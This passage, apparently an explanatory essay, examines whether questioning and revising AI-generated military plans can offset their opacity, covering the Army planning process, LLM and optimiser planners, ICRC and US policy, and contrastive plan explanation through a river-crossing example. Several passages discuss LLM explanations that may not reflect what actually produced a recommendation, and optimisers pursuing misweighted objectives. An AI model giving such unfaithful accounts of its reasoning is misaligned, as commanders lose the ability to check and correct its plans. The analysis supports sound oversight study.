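# Interactive AI tools in military planning: can questioning and revising a machine's plan make up for its opacity?

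## How military staffs plan and why a machine's plan can be opaque

Military planning turns a mission, such as taking a town or opening a road, into orders that hundreds or thousands of people can carry out together. The commander makes the decisions, and a staff of officers gathers information, develops options and writes the orders. Armed forces are now giving parts of this work to artificial intelligence (AI) tools that can propose a plan within seconds. Such a tool is often opaque, meaning that users cannot tell how or why it reached its plan.

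Some researchers and officers think interaction could make up for the opacity of a machine's plan. Planners would question the plan, revise it with the machine and, over months of use, learn the machine's tendencies as they would a colleague's. Judging this idea requires knowing what a staff gains from planning by hand and what exactly is opaque about a machine's plan.

### The seven steps

The US Army plans by a seven-step method, the military decision-making process (MDMP). In *Military Decision-Making Process*, which introduces an Army handbook on the subject, Kuczynski (2023) describes the MDMP as a systematic way to apply thinking and doctrine to a problem, and warns that staffs need time and training to master it. Staffs spend most of their effort on courses of action (COAs). Each COA is one complete option for carrying out the mission, specifying who does what, where, when and with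 what support.

In an invented example, a division orders one of its brigades, about 4,000 soldiers, to cross a river and hold a road junction on the far bank within 48 hours. The division lends the brigade enough equipment for a single bridge. The step names come from a staff officers' guide from The Lightning Press, a publisher of military handbooks.

1. Receipt of mission. The division's order arrives. The staff collects maps, annexes and recent reports and works out how much time it has. The commander gives first guidance and divides up the time. By an Army rule of thumb a headquarters keeps a third of it, here 16 hours, and leaves the rest to the units below.
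2. Mission analysis. Each staff section updates its running estimate, a continuous record of the facts and assumptions in its own field. Intelligence officers study the ground and the enemy. Engineers find two places where the banks would bear a bridge: a northern site with good roads, in view of the enemy, and a southern one behind woods, with one poor track. The staff also drafts a problem statement and a mission statement, which Small Wars Journal counts among the main products of this step. The commander approves the mission statement and issues the commander's intent, a short statement of the operation's purpose and the end state wanted.
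3. COA development. The staff works out two options. In one, the brigade crosses in the north at night behind smoke and artillery fire. In the other, a battalion pretends to cross in the north while the rest cross in the south. The Marine Corps Association's *The Marine Corps Planning Process*, which covers a close relative of the MDMP, includes among its tests that COAs differ from each other and that each covers all the tasks. The commander chooses which options deserve further work.
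4. COA analysis. Officers play each option through in a war game, move by move, with one of them acting for the enemy. They discover that the bridging trucks would reach the southern site only after dawn. The staff adds a branch, a variation prepared in advance for something that may well happen. The commander has already set the criteria for judging the options.
5. COA comparison. The staff scores both options against those criteria, for instance speed, expected losses and risk, and recommends one. The commander may attend or wait for the result.
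6. COA approval. The commander accepts, changes or rejects the recommendation. Here the commander chooses the southern crossing, on condition that engineers repair the track during the first night, and accepts the risk that the enemy will notice them.
7. Orders production. The staff turns the decision into a written order with maps and timetables, the commander approves it, and the staff briefs the battalions.

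Planning gives the staff an understanding of the plan as well as an order. The logistics officer who timed the southern track, for example, knows that the plan fails in heavy rain and will recognize the problem if it rains. *ATP 5-0.2-1*, a U.S. Army reference guide for staffs, asks officers to record and understand the reasoning behind a plan because they need it later to assess whether the operation is working. Errors carry forward too, and the Center for Army Lessons Learned, which collects the Army's experience for training, warns that those from early steps become a growing problem as planning continues. If the engineers misjudge the southern bank in step two, every later product that relies on their assessment is wrong too.

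When a tool delivers a finished COA at step three, the staff miss the work that would have taught them its weak points. An article in War on the Rocks, a defence journal, argues that checking a polished recommendation at machine speed is a different mental task from building one. The manual process also has flaws. The same article cites an Army finding that commanders routinely leave briefings without the knowledge they need because their staffs present raw data instead of analysis.

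### How decision aids produce a plan

A decision aid is software that recommends or compares options and leaves the decision to a person. Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Saying "AI"*, trace such aids to the 1970s, when developers built them from intricate decision trees, and describe a later shift from writing rules by hand to training systems on data. They also argue that a criticism of one type of military AI often doesn't apply to another, which is certainly true of criticisms about opacity.

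Rule-based planners apply instructions that experts have written down, such as "do not bridge where the enemy has direct observation unless smoke is available". Park, Shim and Kim (2026), in *Architecture of an AI-Based Automated Course of Action Generation System*, rate these systems highly for interpretability. A user can check which rule the program applied and read it, but may not notice that a rule is missing. For example, a program with no rule for soft ground will send tanks across a marsh without any warning.

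Optimisers search for the plan with the best score. For the river crossing, a designer might tell the program to minimise

*aT + bL + cF*

where *T* is the number of hours until the last company is across, *L* is the expected losses, *F* is the fuel used, and *a*, *b* and *c* are weights that fix how much each counts. The program must also respect constraints, such as one bridge and a limited number of vehicles per hour. All of this is readable in the code, but an ordinary user sees only the winning timetable. A low value for *b* would make the program trade lives for hours, and nothing in the timetable would reveal it.

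The choice of what to count matters as much as the weights. An optimiser would optimise for a bad measure more thoroughly than any staff would. In *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Military Decision-Making Process*, a study of AI in planning, the Italian Army major Gallitelli cites the American body count in Vietnam. Units inflated the number of enemy dead to please their superiors, and only 2 per cent of American commanders in a later study thought the count was an effective measure of success.

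In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error. It plays a simulated battle many thousands of times, receives a numerical reward for good results, and adjusts itself to increase the total reward it can expect. The result is a policy, a function that takes a situation and returns an action. In modern systems the policy is a neural network, a very large set of numerical weights. Park and colleagues class deep reinforcement learning among "end-to-end" models, which go straight from raw data to an output without intermediate stages designed by people. They credit such models with speed and scale, and report that critics fault them for poor interpretability. The user of a trained policy cannot tell from its weights why it selects the southern site. The user usually cannot see the reward or the simulator either, although knowing that mud never slows a truck in the simulator, for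 example, would help explain the plan.

A large language model (LLM) is a neural network that has learned from large amounts of text to predict the next token, or word fragment. It writes by repeating that prediction. An LLM can take the division's order and the commander's intent in plain English and return a COA in the same form, as the experimental system COA-GPT does. An LLM will also give reasons on request, but it generates them by the same process of prediction, so a persuasive paragraph about the southern site does not prove that those reasons produced the recommendation. The user also cannot tell from the text whether the model calculated the crossing times or wrote down plausible ones.

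Defense One's *Agentic-AI tools aim to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’* (2026) reports an argument by Vishal Sikka, a former chief technology officer of the software company SAP, that an LLM performs a limited number of operations for each token, so a sufficiently complex task exceeds what it can compute and the answer will contain errors. The argument is strongest for short answers. Designers can loosen the limit by letting the model write out its working at length, or by having it pass a plan's timetable to a separate optimiser or simulator. This improves the plan but makes it harder to follow, since the planner reads one program's account of another program's calculations.

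### Three sources of opacity

A machine's plan can be opaque because there is too much to follow. Twelve companies can cross a single bridge in 479,001,600 different orders. An optimiser can rule out most of them in bulk and keep a complete log of how it did so, but no officer will read the log before the crossing starts. The plan is then opaque in practice, although an analyst with enough time could trace the result to its causes. A good summary or display can show some of those causes to a staff in a hurry.

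Opacity in principle remains however much time an analyst has. Even with access to every weight and multiplication in a trained neural network, the analyst will not find a line that rejects the northern site because the enemy can see it. Training adjusted the weights until the outputs scored well, and nobody wrote reasons into them. "In principle" is a little too strong, because researchers can recover parts of what happens inside such networks, but they do not yet recover a full set of reasons that a brigade staff could read and check overnight.

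Secrecy can make a plan opaque regardless of how the software works. A vendor may refuse to disclose its rules, weights or training data, even where a planner could understand them. The Cipher Brief column *Agentic AI and the “Human-in-the-Loop” Luxury in Modern Defense* advises procurement officers to reject any company whose product relies on "proprietary reasoning" that is hard to audit, and calls for software to log why it chose one course of action over another. Governments also keep designs secret. Wood and colleagues say they had to infer parts of how some military systems work because the designs are classified or only partly public.

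The columnist's demand would be most effective against secrecy. Buyers could read a rule-based planner's reasons in its log. But a neural network's log contains either numbers or more generated text, so even a buyer with full access to it may learn little.

Human planners are opaque too, since a commander cannot inspect an operations officer's brain. But the commander can question the officer, ask for a different plan, and remember how the officer's earlier plans turned out. The case for interactive tools rests on this comparison between human and machine planners.

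### Explainable AI and interactive tools

The first large attempt to deal with the problem was Explainable AI, a programme run by the Pentagon's research agency DARPA from 2017 to 2021. It aimed to build learning systems that were easier to explain without much loss of performance, and to give users explanations that would help them understand a system, trust it to the right degree and manage it. Methods in this field include marking the parts of an image that most influenced a classification, ranking inputs by their effect on a result, and fitting a simple model, such as a short decision tree, to imitate a complicated one.

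The simplest planning tools give one recommendation with an explanation, and the user cannot question them further. Suppose such a tool proposes the southern crossing and lists concealment, low expected losses and distance from enemy artillery as its advantages. The brigade's engineer wants to know what happens if the river rises by half a metre, but the display does not answer that question because its designer did not foresee it.

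An interactive tool lets the engineer choose what to investigate. Querying means asking about the plan, such as why the tool chose the southern site. Revising means giving the tool new instructions or constraints, such as a higher river level, and getting a new plan back. If the tool then switches to the northern site, the engineer learns that the plan depends on the water level, whatever the attached explanation said. This method relies only on the tool's behaviour, so a staff can use it even when the tool's inner workings are secret or opaque in principle. Its weakness is that someone must think to test the water level.

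Vendors already sell interfaces of this kind. Palantir, an American data-analysis company, offers MetaConstellation, a platform that combines satellite, radar and other data. Wood and colleagues report Palantir's claim that users can ask the platform questions in plain English to learn more about a recommendation or clarify an output, but they caution that journalists tend to repeat the company's marketing without scrutiny.

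### Planning tools in late 2026

In the United States, such software is already in use outside the laboratory. Stanley (2026), the chief digital and AI officer of the Department of War (the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense), told a House subcommittee in May that wartime use was proving the power of AI-enabled warfighting, and that the remaining question was how to extend it to more than three million users.

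GenAI.mil, a platform that gives Department of War personnel access to commercial AI models, has the widest reach. It opened on 9 December 2025 with a version of Google's Gemini (Department of War, *The War Department Unleashes AI on New GenAI.mil Platform*, 2025). *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week* (Graham, 2026) attributes that figure to a top defence official. In August 2026 the department added ChatGPT Mil, a version of OpenAI's chatbot, for "document-heavy unclassified work" that includes planning and logistics. ChatGPT Mil is interactive, so a staff officer can easily ask it for a second draft. It can help with the paperwork of planning, but the department has cleared it only for unclassified information, including sensitive unclassified information, so officers cannot give it a classified war plan.

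Agent Network, which the department launched in June 2026, is closer to the commander's decision. According to the Department of War's *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*, the network's agents (programs that carry out tasks on a user's behalf) continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and turn what they find into options for commanders "within seconds". Palantir and a smaller firm, Lumbra, supply the technology, and the commands for the Pacific, Latin America and Europe are partners. Much of the announcement concerns targeting, but MeriTalk's *DOD Launches Agent Network for AI-Enabled Battle Management* reports that officials said the agents would also help to recommend courses of action.

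The department promises that Agent Network will not select or strike targets by itself, that commanders will make every decision, and that testing will be rigorous. The announcement does not mention any way for a commander to question an option or see what it is based on. Opacity may also grow with the number of agents. A defence intelligence official outside the programme told Defense One that many offices were starting to deploy agents, that tracking how each one performs was a major challenge, and that governing them all would be nearly impossible.

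Thunderforge is the tool designed most directly for planning staffs. The Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon's link to technology companies, awarded the prototype contract in March 2025 to Scale AI, with Anduril and Microsoft as partners (DefenseScoop, 2025). The unit says the tool combines LLMs, AI-driven simulations and "interactive agent-based wargaming" to help the Pacific and European commands develop campaigns and allocate resources (Defense One, 2025). These functions cover the MDMP from mission analysis to the war game. *Securing America's Decision Advantage*, written for Scale AI (Tadross and Jonker, 2026), also describes agents that run thousands of simulations overnight to test a plan's assumptions, but presents them as a future capability.

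Scale AI, the vendor, advertises its work on Thunderforge with the figure "36% faster". *Test More Courses of Action (COAs) and Plan 36% Faster*, its advertisement for a company eBook, applies the figure to strategic and operational planning time as a whole. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of text promoting the same eBook, an unnamed defence research organisation found in independent testing that teams completed mission analysis 36 per cent faster, with output at least as good as that of control groups. This claim is narrower, because mission analysis is one of seven planning steps. If it took a third of a staff's planning time, the saving on the whole process would be 12 per cent. Neither source reports how well the faster teams understood what they had produced.

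## What a planner must understand before relying on a machine's plan

Timing a staff is easy. Finding out how well it understands a plan is harder, because officers can grasp one part of the matter and miss another. Adequate understanding means enough grasp of a plan, its reasons and the tool's limits to accept, change or reject the plan responsibly. It has four objects:

- The plan: what each unit does and when, and what must be true for the plan to work. The southern crossing needs a track that can carry the bridging trucks during the first night.
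- The reasons for preferring it: woods hide the southern site, while the enemy can see the northern one.
- The machine: where the tool goes wrong, for instance because mud never slows a truck in its simulator.
- The situation: the ground, weather, enemy and civilians as they are now, which may differ from the tool's data.

An officer needs to know when the machine's output is likely to be wrong, and Nathan Wood, the lead author of *Stop Saying "AI"*, puts such predictability ahead of explanation. Understanding the machine in this sense does not require reading its weights, but skill in using the tool does not guarantee it. According to *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing*, people confuse knowing how to operate a device with knowing how its parts produce its behaviour. Someone who asks how a wireless speaker "works" usually wants instructions for pairing it with a phone.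 An officer may likewise write excellent prompts without knowing what the tool leaves out.

A planner can know one of the four things without knowing the others. A battalion's operations officer may know the southern timetable but not that it was chosen for concealment. If enemy drones start to patrol the woods, that officer will carry on with the plan even though it no longer hides the movement. The intelligence officer may know the reason but never notice how many vehicles the plan puts on one poor track. An engineer who walked the bank last week may know the ground better than any database, yet accept the tool's travel times because they look like measurements. A staff that understands the plan, the reasons and the machine may still not know that families began fleeing along the track that morning, and send its trucks into them.

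No single officer has to know everything. Staffs have long divided knowledge among their sections, which use the war game to find conflicts between their parts of the plan.

### Four tests

An examiner can measure understanding by setting tasks.

1. Name the assumption whose failure would sink the plan. The officer writes it down before seeing any list from the tool. The examiner then reruns the plan in a simulator with each assumption false in turn and checks whether the officer chose one that matters. For the southern crossing, dry weather is a good answer. "The enemy may resist" is true of every plan and earns nothing.
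2. Find a planted error. The examiner changes one figure, for example by doubling the number of vehicles the bridge can carry in an hour. The set must include sound plans too. An officer who rejects all of 20 plans, 10 of them faulty, catches every error and throws away 10 good plans. Subtracting the rate of false alarms from the rate of detections gives that officer a score of zero.
3. Predict how the plan will change. The officer writes down what the tool will do if the river rises by half a metre, and the examiner reruns it. This measures knowledge of the machine and of what drives its choices. An officer can get full marks by correctly predicting that the tool will send trucks into a swamp, so the examiner should also ask whether the new plan is any good.
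4. Adapt the plan with the tool off. The examiner announces that the network has failed and that four bridging trucks have broken down, and gives the staff half an hour with paper maps. Experienced officers judge the result. This tests knowledge of the plan and the situation, under conditions that an enemy with jammers would try to create.

Most of these tests belong in exercises, because a staff with 16 hours to plan a crossing does not have time for them. But the first test takes five minutes, so a commander could require it before approving each plan.

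### The feeling of understanding

Asking officers how well they understand a plan would be easier, but psychologists have good reason to distrust their answers. *The Illusion of Explanatory Depth* (Waytz, 2017) recounts how Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil coined that term in 2002 for people's belief that they understand the world in far more detail than they do.

*Understanding, fast and shallow* describes an experiment in which participants learned to use a seven-point scale, with examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding. They rated how well they understood the workings of 48 items, such as zips and can openers, then wrote step-by-step causal explanations of four of them. Next they answered a question that required knowing the mechanism, read an expert's explanation, and rated their understanding again. In several versions of the experiment, people rated their understanding lower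 after they had to explain. Later researchers found this illusion of understanding in experts as well as novices.

People overrated their grasp of causal mechanisms more than their grasp of facts, film plots or procedures such as cooking pasta. *Knowing the limits of one's understanding* (Mills and Keil, 2004) likewise describes adults as much more accurate about procedures, stories and facts. A military order is largely a procedure, so an officer who feels sure of the timetable is probably right. Whether the timetable will produce a bridgehead is a causal question, and the officer is more likely to be overconfident about that. This extrapolates from household objects to battle plans, but both combine procedure and cause.

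Explanations from a machine could strengthen the illusion. *Misconceptions in Physics Explainer Videos and the Illusion of Understanding* says learners are especially likely to overrate their understanding when someone explains something to them, because they mistake understanding what they can observe for understanding the mechanism underneath. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* suggests that people may also believe they know whatever they can easily get from a search engine or an AI, especially if they regard the source as an authority. Training may not protect them, since *The Illusion of Depth of Understanding* (2009) argues that scientists may have the same illusion.

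An interactive planning tool is such a source, always available and usually fluent. But Rozenblit and Keil's procedure also contains a remedy, because having to explain lowered people's ratings of their own understanding. A commander can ask the operations officer to explain, with the screen off, why the southern site is better.

### How much understanding is enough

Stakes, reversibility and time can be put into one rough rule. Further checking is worth its cost when

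*p × d × L > C*

where *p* is the probability that the plan has a serious flaw, *d* is the chance that the checking would find it in time, *L* is the loss it would cause, and *C* is the cost of the delay. Suppose the brigade's staff sees a 4 per cent chance of a flaw that would cost 300 casualties, and two more hours of questions would reveal it half the time. The questions save 6 casualties on average (0.04 × 0.5 × 300). If the delay lets the enemy dig in and costs 4, the staff should keep asking. For a patrol that can turn back at the first sign of trouble, the loss might be 10 casualties instead of 300. The questions then save 0.2 on average, and the patrol should leave.

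The weak point is *p*, because a staff using a new tool has little idea how often its plans contain serious flaws, and they can't judge this from how polished the output is. That uncertainty is a reason to learn about the machine before an operation, when delay does little harm.

The law also sets requirements that a commander may not set aside for speed. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) explains that international humanitarian law, which governs conduct in war, covers any use of AI in warfare. People who plan attacks must distinguish military targets from civilians, take all feasible precautions, and not attack when the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the anticipated military advantage. The word "feasible" allows for some haste, but planners must still make these judgements even when time is short.

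The ICRC's *Submission to the United Nations Secretary-General on Artificial Intelligence* (April 2025) applies these duties to decision aids. Humans must determine the lawfulness of the attacks they "plan, decide upon or execute", and they remain accountable for those determinations. The duty therefore falls on the staff as well as the officer who gives the order. The ICRC objects to an officer launching an attack based solely on a tool's output, as a "human rubber stamp", but it does not object to the tools as such. It notes that some armed forces already use computed estimates of civilian casualties as one source among several, and it thinks AI could help planners choose weapons that do less harm.

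An annex contains 16 preliminary recommendations for decision aids used in connection with force or detention. Several of them correspond closely to the four objects of understanding:

- On the reasons, interfaces should let users challenge an output and see the causal link between inputs and outputs, without burying them in information.
- On the machine, every user should have training that gives "an adequate understanding" of how the system functions, how it generates outputs and where its limits lie. Developers should record the limits of their testing, including whether they tested only in simulation.
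- On the situation, users must check the output against all other information reasonably available.

The ICRC also recommends "tactical patience", which can mean deliberately slowing down at certain points in planning so that officers have time to deliberate.

These recommendations do not bind states. They are also milder than the ICRC's position on autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human intervention. The ICRC calls for a ban on any such weapon whose functioning and effects a user cannot understand, predict and explain. For decision aids, it asks developers to maximise transparency and leaves opaque tools legal in principle. This difference makes sense if a person judges the recommendation before an attack, but it makes much less sense if that person does not understand the plan.

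### American and allied policy

American policy sets standards for AI systems but specifies less about what their users must understand. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), issued on 5 June, requires national security agencies to assure that their AI is reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. It defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and take corrective action. A planning tool could meet all four standards even if nobody in the headquarters knew why it had recommended one site over another. The memorandum comes closest to addressing users' understanding when it orders a training curriculum, due within 120 days, on the capabilities and limitations of current AI. It also holds commanders accountable "at every level of command", but that passage concerns civil liberties and privacy, not whether a commander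 understands a plan.

The wording is more explicit for weapons. A 2023 directive requires them to be designed so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", according to AP's *Trump calls for military to accelerate use of AI while protecting Americans* (2026). The White House gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive. Software that only proposes plans to a staff is not a weapon system, so the directive does not clearly cover it.

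Targeting doctrine is closer to a staff's work, and the Pentagon revised it in April 2026. *Pentagon sees broader role for AI in setting military targets*, a Bloomberg report in The Straits Times, quotes the new text as foreseeing "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". The doctrine warns that relying exclusively on AI poses serious moral and legal dilemmas, and it calls for unambiguous ethical guidelines but does not supply them.

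The Department of War's (2026) AI strategy, which Secretary Pete Hegseth signed on 9 January, prioritizes speed. It covers AI agents "from campaign planning to kill chain execution" but does not require users to understand what the agents produce. Hegseth wrote that the risks of moving too slowly outweigh "the risks of imperfect alignment", meaning that systems may not behave quite as intended. The Decoder's *The Pentagon's new AI playbook treats slow adoption as a bigger risk* reports that the Department of the Navy later adopted the same trade-off, although its goals include better AI literacy among personnel.

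Hegseth also wants the latest commercial models in use within 30 days of their public release. This may well give staffs better plans, but what they learn about where a model fails will be useful for less time, because they may be working with its successor a few weeks later. The ICRC asks developers to retest a tool whenever a modification alters its function or effects, which would be hard to do thoroughly at that pace.

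Britain's 2022 policy on defence AI lists understanding among its five ethical principles and requires the relevant people to understand AI systems and their outputs "appropriately". NATO's 2021 principles for the responsible use of AI include explainability and traceability. Neither document specifies how much understanding is enough, so a British staff officer would still have to work out what "appropriately" means when planning a river crossing.

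### The argument for interactive tools

The case for interactive tools can be written as five premises:

1. Responsible use of a machine's plan requires adequate understanding.
2. Querying and revising supply the information that planners are missing.
3. The tool's answers are faithful, meaning that they report what in fact produced the recommendation.
4. Planners do ask, in the time they have.
5. What planners learn moves their reliance the right way, so that they accept more of the good plans and fewer of the bad ones.

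If all five are true, interactive tools can let planners use a plan responsibly even when nobody can follow how the machine produced it.

Premise 1 is a claim about duty. The others are claims about tools and people, which experiments and field reports can support or undermine, and one can fail while the rest hold. A tool might give faithful answers to questions that a tired officer doesn't think to ask, or a planner might ask good questions, get good answers and trust a bad plan more because the conversation went well. If premises 2 to 5 each held 80 per cent of the time, independently, all four would hold together only 41 per cent of the time (0.8⁴). In practice they are probably linked, since a staff with time to ask questions also has time to think about the answers.

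Premise 3 matters most for querying, because a revised plan shows directly what the first one depended on.

Anyone who rejects premise 1 accepts that a commander may responsibly follow a plan that nobody understands. On that view, being able to question the plan is at most a convenience.

### A sound plan that no commander can follow

*Alien Oracles* (Hill and Blair, 2025) presents the hardest case for premise 1. Andrew Hill holds a chair of management at the US Army War College, and Dustin Blair is an Army officer at its Cyber Command. They begin with Ulysses S. Grant's 1863 campaign against Vicksburg, in which he left his supply depots behind and marched his army deep into enemy territory to attack the city from the rear. His subordinate William Tecumseh Sherman, an excellent general, expected disaster but did his part anyway, and the city fell.

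Hill and Blair expect advanced AI to put commanders in Sherman's position, and they argue this in three steps. First, AI will develop better strategies than people in some complex domains, because it can find faint patterns in huge amounts of data and can practise against itself without human habits. Second, the more creative a strategy is, the harder it will be for people to understand. Their example is a move that AlphaGo, a program for the board game Go, played against the champion Lee Sedol. Experts first thought the move was a mistake, but it proved pivotal. Third, explanations will not solve this problem, because a commander at war has no time to check whether a machine's stated reasons are the real ones.

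A commander who follows a machine's plan that nobody understands is risking lives on it, but one who rejects it may lose to an enemy more willing to follow its own machine's plans.

The second step is the weakest. A plan, like many mathematical proofs, can be very hard to find but easy to follow once found. Grant's plan was like this. Sherman understood what the army would do and need, but disagreed about the risk. Grant also understood his own plan and could have defended it. With an alien oracle, there may be no one who understands the plan or can defend it. Games are also an easier case than war, because a program can play millions of them under fixed rules and learn who won each time. In war, as the ICRC points out, opponents deceive and adapt, and training data can lose their value soon after the fighting starts.

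Still, the case is possible, and the strength of premise 1 depends on how a commander should respond to it. Hill and Blair reply that a good record can justify trust even when an explanation cannot. Sherman followed Grant because he knew him. Similarly, people rely on medicines without being able to explain how they work.

How much a record proves depends on its length. If a tool has produced *n* plans without a disaster, the true rate of disaster could still be as high as about 3/*n*, at the usual 95 per cent level of confidence. Thirty clean exercises are therefore compatible with one disaster in every ten plans, and it takes about 300 to bring the limit below 1 per cent. The calculation also assumes that the exercises resemble the war to come and that nobody replaces the model partway through. Few headquarters will ever have such a record for large plans. Simulated battles can provide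 enough trials, but they test plans only against the simulator's model of ground conditions.

Hill and Blair propose that, as a substitute for a long track record, several independently developed AI systems analyse the same problem. People would trust a recommendation more if the systems agreed and look closer if they disagreed. Hill and Blair take the idea from field artillery, where a mission goes ahead only if separately calculated firing data match within a tolerance.

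Comparing plans from several systems is a good way to catch errors that the systems make independently. If three systems each go wrong one time in ten, independently, all three go wrong together one time in a thousand. But if all three use a map that is missing a marsh, they will make the same error, and comparing their plans won't reveal it.

Planning also differs from gunnery in having more than one good answer. Two sound systems may choose different crossing sites, and the other systems are less likely to find an original plan. A rule that the systems must agree would tend to reject Grant's march, which is the kind of plan the proposal should save. The proposal would work better if the other systems looked for ways the plan could fail instead of producing their own.

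Commanders rely on weather forecasts they could not derive and on informants they have never met, and they can answer for the decision to trust a source with a good record. The objection that commanders cannot answer for what they do not understand would, in its simplest form, rule out this reliance too. Unlike a machine, a forecaster can be held to account, but that does not help the commander understand the forecast.

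The objection to relying on a tool's record is much stronger for attacks, because the law requires a person to weigh the expected civilian harm against the military advantage. Suppose a machine's plan for a river crossing includes shelling a power station 40 kilometres from the river, and nobody can say what this contributes to the crossing. The staff can estimate the civilian harm but not the military advantage, so they cannot judge whether the attack is proportionate, even if the tool has produced 300 successful plans. If the puzzling part of the plan is the order in which twelve companies cross the bridge, this legal objection does not apply, and a commander might reasonably rely on the tool's record.

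Premise 1 therefore holds most firmly for attacks and more loosely for the rest of a plan, depending on the stakes and whether the commander can undo the decision. Carrying out the plan adds a practical limit, because battalions that do not know the purpose of a movement cannot improvise a replacement when the radio fails.

A difference between two simulator runs is weak evidence of the "concrete and direct" military advantage that the law requires. A defender of the oracle might say that the staff could rerun the plan without the attack on the power station, find that the estimated chance of success drops from 80 to 55 per cent, and cite that drop as the advantage without needing an explanation. But the ICRC would not accept the drop alone. The staff would also need evidence from outside the tool that the station matters to the enemy's defence of the river.

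## Asking a planning tool why, why not and what if

People who question a plan usually have an alternative in mind. Krarup, Krivic and colleagues (2021), in *Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions*, showed 15 people videos of three computer-generated plans and collected 168 questions. All but 11 were "why" questions, and about 90 per cent of the total were contrastive, meaning they asked why the plan did one thing rather than another. People often leave the alternative unsaid. An officer who asks why a convoy is taking the north road generally wants to know why it isn't taking the south road.

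These participants knew the rules of the problems they were looking at. People who don't may start with different questions. Krarup and colleagues cite a study in which people assessing a program that played the video game StarCraft mostly asked "what" questions, because they were trying to uncover hidden information about the game. A staff in its first week with a new tool would probably ask mostly "what" questions too.

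A solver, meaning a program such as an optimiser that calculates a plan from an explicit description of the problem, can answer five kinds of question:

| Question | Example | How a solver can answer |
|---|---|---|
| Why this step? | Why does the smoke start at 0200? | Find the later steps that need it, or remove it and plan again |
| Why not that option? (contrastive) | Why not the south road? | Force the option, plan again and compare |
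| What if an input changes? (counterfactual) | What if the river rises by half a metre? | Change the input and plan again |
| Why can't it be done? | Why can't everyone be across by dawn? | Find the goals that conflict |
| What does the plan assume? | What has to stay true? | List the facts that the plan's steps depend on |

In *Explainable Planning*, Fox, Long and Magazzeni (2017) drew up an early list of such questions and warned against answers that state the obvious. An officer learns nothing from the explanation that a step "got me closer to the goal", since every step in a sensible plan does that.

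### Turning a question into a constraint

The problem description in a solver lists the available actions, what each one requires and changes, the starting facts, the goal and a measure of cost. The search program is separate from this description, so a tool can alter the description and run the same search again. Krarup and colleagues build their method on this:

1. The officer asks a question, such as "why not the south road?"
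2. The tool turns the question into a constraint, *φ*: the convoy must use the south road.
3. The tool adds the constraint to the original problem, *Π*. Any plan for the restricted problem, written *Π × φ*, is also a plan for the original one, but it satisfies *φ* as well.
4. The solver finds a plan for the restricted problem, and the tool shows both plans side by side with their costs.

The officer can then add another constraint or go back and try a different one.

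Fox and colleagues worked through an example with two robot rovers that had to photograph an object and collect rock and soil data. The solver's plan took 53 units of time and sent rover 0 for the rock. To find out why rover 1 didn't take the rock sample, they removed that action from rover 0's options and planned again. The new plan took 63 units and gave every job to rover 1. To find out why rover 0 now did nothing, they required the solver to use it, and the solver added a pointless drive. When they required rover 0 to achieve one of the goals without sampling the rock, the solver found no plan. Replanning had shown that rover 0 was useless for anything except the rock, but someone had to read the problem description to learn why: rover 0 could not reach the soil site, and only rover 1 had a camera suited to the photograph.

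The wording of a constraint also affects the result. If an officer requires only that the convoy start down the south road, the solver may turn it round after a hundred metres and return to the original plan.

Solvers for large problems seldom guarantee the best plan, so adding a constraint can sometimes improve the result, and the difference between the two plans is not an exact measure of how much worse the officer's alternative is. Krarup and colleagues put randomly generated questions to a solver on standard test problems, and some of the constrained plans were better than the originals. One plan's duration fell from about 256 units of time to 171. A "why not?" question can therefore uncover a better plan, but a poor search can also make a good alternative look bad. In the same tests, the solver found no plan for 86 of 840 questions within its time limit, usually three minutes, but this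 did not prove that no plan existed. The median delay, compared with the original planning time, was under four seconds for every problem.

When no plan can meet all of an officer's goals, the officer needs to know which ones conflict. *Exploring Plan Space through Conversation* (Fouilhé, Eifler and colleagues, 2026) uses two terms to describe such conflicts. A minimal unsolvable subset is a set of goals that no plan can meet together, although dropping any one of them makes the rest achievable. A minimal correction set is a set of goals whose removal makes the whole problem solvable, with no goal given up needlessly. Suppose the commander wants to cross in the south, finish by dawn and send the tanks first, but the bridging trucks cannot reach the southern site before dawn. "South" and "by dawn" form a minimal unsolvable subset, and giving up either one is a minimal correction. The solver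 can identify these two options for the commander to choose between.

Krarup and colleagues also had 20 volunteers question a warehouse plan. Ten of them saw the differences between the two plans highlighted, and their median response was that they "somewhat agreed" that the explanations were satisfying. The other ten, who saw the plans without highlighting, were neutral. These ratings measure how well the volunteers felt they understood the plan, and nobody tested them on the plan itself. Rozenblit and Keil's experiments showed that such ratings are unreliable.

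### The price of an hour

Suppose a tool has to choose a route for the brigade's ammunition convoy. It gives each route a score, and the lowest score wins:

*score = hours + 20 × probability of losing the convoy*

- North takes 4 hours with a 0.10 probability of loss, so it scores 4 + 20 × 0.10 = 6.0.
- South takes 6 hours with a 0.04 probability of loss, so it scores 6 + 20 × 0.04 = 6.8.

The tool recommends the northern route. When an officer asks "why not south?", the tool makes a new plan that has to use the southern route and reports that it scores 0.8 points lower. The southern plan loses 2 points for the extra hours and gains back 1.2 for the lower risk.

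The officer can now see the weight of 20 at work. It makes one hour worth five percentage points of risk. North saves two hours in return for six more points of risk, or three points per hour, which is a good bargain at the tool's rate. A commander willing to accept only two points per hour would think it a bad one. The two routes tie when

*4 + 0.10w = 6 + 0.04w*

which gives *w* = 2 / 0.06, or about 33.3. With any weight above that, the tool would recommend south.

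A programmer may have picked 20 because it gave reasonable results in testing. The commander is responsible for deciding how much danger to accept for an earlier arrival, and the MDMP already expects the commander to set the criteria for comparing options. The staff can ask the commander, without mentioning weights, whether he or she would accept a six-point higher chance of losing the convoy to have the ammunition two hours sooner.

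Changing the other inputs is just as informative. If the probability of loss in the north were 0.14 instead of 0.10, north would also score 6.8 and the routes would tie. An intelligence officer who knows that the estimate could easily be off by four percentage points will treat the recommendation as close to a toss-up. If engineers could cut the southern journey to less than 5.2 hours by repairing the track, south would win with the weight unchanged. Here querying has the benefit claimed in premise 2, because the officers learn what the recommendation depends on and which of them can act on it.

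### A wrong number in the data

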